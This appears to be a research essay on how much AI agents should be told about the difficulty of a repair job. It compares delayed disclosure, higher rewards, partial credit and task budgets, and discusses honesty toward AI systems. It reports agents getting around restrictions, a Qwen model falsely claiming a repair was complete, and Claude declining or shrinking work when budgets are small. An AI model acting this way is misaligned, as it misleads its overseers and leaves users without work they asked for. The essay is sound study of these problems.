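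OpenAI's model was persistent because of its training, so the case does not show that a message about difficulty would have the same effect. But if delay works, it turns a 4-hour attempt at a hard job into a 12-hour one, so even an agent that misbehaves at a constant hourly rate would do so three times as often per hard job. An agent that meets a restriction when it is close to finishing may also have more reason to get around it. A developer who uses delay should therefore monitor the later hours at least as closely as the early ones and tell the agent to stop and ask when it meets a restriction.

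### Honesty towards AI systems

A disclosure policy also raises the question of what a developer owes an AI agent. Anthropic lists among its obligations to Claude explaining its reasoning and telling Claude what it needs to know about its situation. It also wants to be honest with Claude more generally, but is still considering how to balance this against other needs, such as testing Claude in artificial scenarios that would be dangerous to create for real. These commitments cover Anthropic's own conduct and don't settle whether Claude needs to know the size of a repair.

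Lukas Finnveden gives a practical argument for honesty in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*. People may want to make deals with AI systems whose goals differ from theirs, for instance by paying a system to reveal those goals. Such a system would have good reason to doubt the offer, because developers control much of what it sees and regularly test it with invented situations. Finnveden therefore proposes that AI companies never deceive their systems about such deals. He also suggests an agreed string of text that appears only alongside true statements, and compensation for systems that suffer harm by helping people, especially if someone deceived them.

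He would still allow some falsehoods, such as fake opportunities to misbehave that test whether a system is safe. He also argues that a company can avoid deception by telling its systems that some of what they have seen on certain topics is false, without saying which parts. By the same reasoning, a developer who announces "you will learn the size of this job at hour 4" withholds a fact but does not deceive the agent.

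Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns the proposal into rules that a company could adopt. Only designated staff could place a statement between "honesty tags", and the company would filter the tags out of everyone else's messages. Each quarter, a compliance officer would review every use of the tags. The draft, which Forethought calls a rough research note, makes exceptions for text used in early training and for adversarial tests on models trained to expect false statements between the tags. The tags could give an agent a reason to believe a disclosure policy, but Forethought intends them for rare, important statements, and an outside developer with a queue of repair jobs would not have access to them.

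There is a reasonable case for allowing delay. No developer tells an agent everything, and choosing when to mention a fact is different from saying something false. An explained delay also leaves the agent free to refuse, and when half the jobs are easy, it earns the agent more than silence would. We don't know whether an AI system has interests that a developer could harm, but the user who needs the repair certainly does.

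But the agent earns less under this policy than it would if it were told the truth immediately, and it earns nothing on average when only one job in ten is easy. A label such as "promising" can also mislead an agent that has never seen the rule. A developer who relies on this may lose credibility with later agents, while still expecting them to report honestly on their own work.

The explained version of the trial helps separate these cases. If delay still works when the agent knows the rule and knows that the developer could have spoken earlier, the developer does not need to mislead it. If the gain disappears, the policy depended on the agent's ignorance, and the case for using it is much weaker.

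Promises made in the trial should also be true. Finnveden lists paying AI systems to show their full abilities among the deals that should be honest, and promising a reward for finishing a repair is similar. The partial-credit notice in the Qwen experiment described a score that the model never received. A developer can avoid this by scoring each run as the notice describes and promising nothing more.

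### Plainer remedies

A developer may be able to get hard jobs done without withholding information, most directly by raising the reward. In the queue where half the jobs are easy, an agent that knows the truth from the start will finish hard jobs if the reward is 12 points instead of 10.

| Policy, half the jobs easy | Jobs finished, of 100 | Points awarded | Agent's average points |
|---|---|---|---|
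| Immediate truth, 10 points per job | 50 | 500 | 3 |
| Truth at hour 4, 10 points per job | 100 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Immediate truth, 12 points per hard job | 100 | 1,100 | 3 |

The delay saves the developer 100 points, the same amount the agent loses on the 50 hard jobs. A developer who can raise the total reward by 10 percent therefore doesn't need the delay. But the developer must be able to tell hard jobs from easy ones, or the agent can claim the higher reward for both. The reward also has to influence the agent. Since promised outcomes made no clear difference to how well models wrote, a developer may have to change the score used in training, which few outside the AI companies can do.

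Partial credit helps an agent that doubts it can finish. Suppose a 12-hour job is worth 15 points, but the agent thinks there is an even chance that a cap will end the run just before it finishes. It expects 7.5 points for up to 12 hours of work and declines. If it instead earns 1.25 points for each hour of verified progress, every hour is worth working, so the agent starts. In the Qwen experiment, many more runs began a repair with partial credit, but none of them finished, so partial credit suits jobs in which a partial repair is useful.

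Smaller tasks have a similar effect and give the developer regular opportunities to check the work. They do not change the total effort required, so if the developer splits a hard job into three 4-hour tasks and divides the 10 points among them, each is worth 3.3 points and a rational agent still declines. Splitting the job could help an agent that gives up when it sees a long list of errors. A developer could divide Qwen's 258 errors into 26 batches of about ten. The model honestly repaired a package with ten errors in only 15 of 100 runs, so at the same success rate the whole job would take around 170 runs. This is slow, but the model never honestly finished the undivided job.

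The prompt could explicitly permit the agent to stop and accurately report what remains, so that it has an alternative to useless work or a false claim of completion. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to make models more truthful in settings where they state things they believe to be false. Prompts that encouraged honesty and further training on general examples that discourage deception were among the most effective methods. Those settings differ from a long repair, so the trial should test whether permission to stop and report reduces false completion claims.

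Permission to stop may also make the agent quit more often. If an honest report earns r points, an agent at hour 4 of a hard but possible job compares r with the 2 points it would gain by finishing. If r is more than 2, the agent would stop every hard job at hour 4. The developer could set r below 2, or give credit only for reports that identify a specific obstacle.

### What developers already tell their agents

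Developers already manage one kind of information that affects when an agent stops, namely how much of its context window remains. The context window is the amount of text a model can refer to at once. Anthropic automatically tells some Claude models, including Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, the total size of this window and, after each tool call, how many tokens remain. Opus 4.7 and later Opus models do not receive these updates, and neither does Sonnet 5.5.

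A developer can instead give these models a "task budget", an advisory limit on the tokens for a whole job. Anthropic's *Task budgets* explains that the model sees a running countdown, so it can set priorities and finish with a summary instead of stopping mid-action. The model may exceed the limit if stopping would be more disruptive than finishing.

In a June 2026 version of this documentation, Anthropic warned that a budget clearly too small for the task, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding job that would take several hours, can make Claude decline the work, reduce its scope or stop early with a partial result. Anthropic gave no figures for how often this happens.

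According to the same documentation, a developer can accidentally make Claude stop too early if their program resends the whole conversation with each request and also subtracts the tokens already used from the budget, because the countdown then falls too fast. Anthropic advises developers to measure how many tokens their jobs use without a budget, then start with a budget large enough for 99 percent of them.

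Accurate information can also remove a mistaken reason to stop. In earlier prompting advice, Anthropic noted that Claude may try to finish its work near the limit of its context window, even if the software will summarise the earlier text and let it continue. Anthropic suggested telling Claude about the summaries and telling it not to stop early to save tokens.

If a developer gives hard jobs a larger budget than easy ones, the agent can tell from the start which jobs are hard, whatever the disclosure policy. Every job in the trial should therefore have the same budget, large enough for a hard one. The developer also should not test one policy on a model that receives automatic updates and another on a model that does not, because the updates alone could change when the agent stops.
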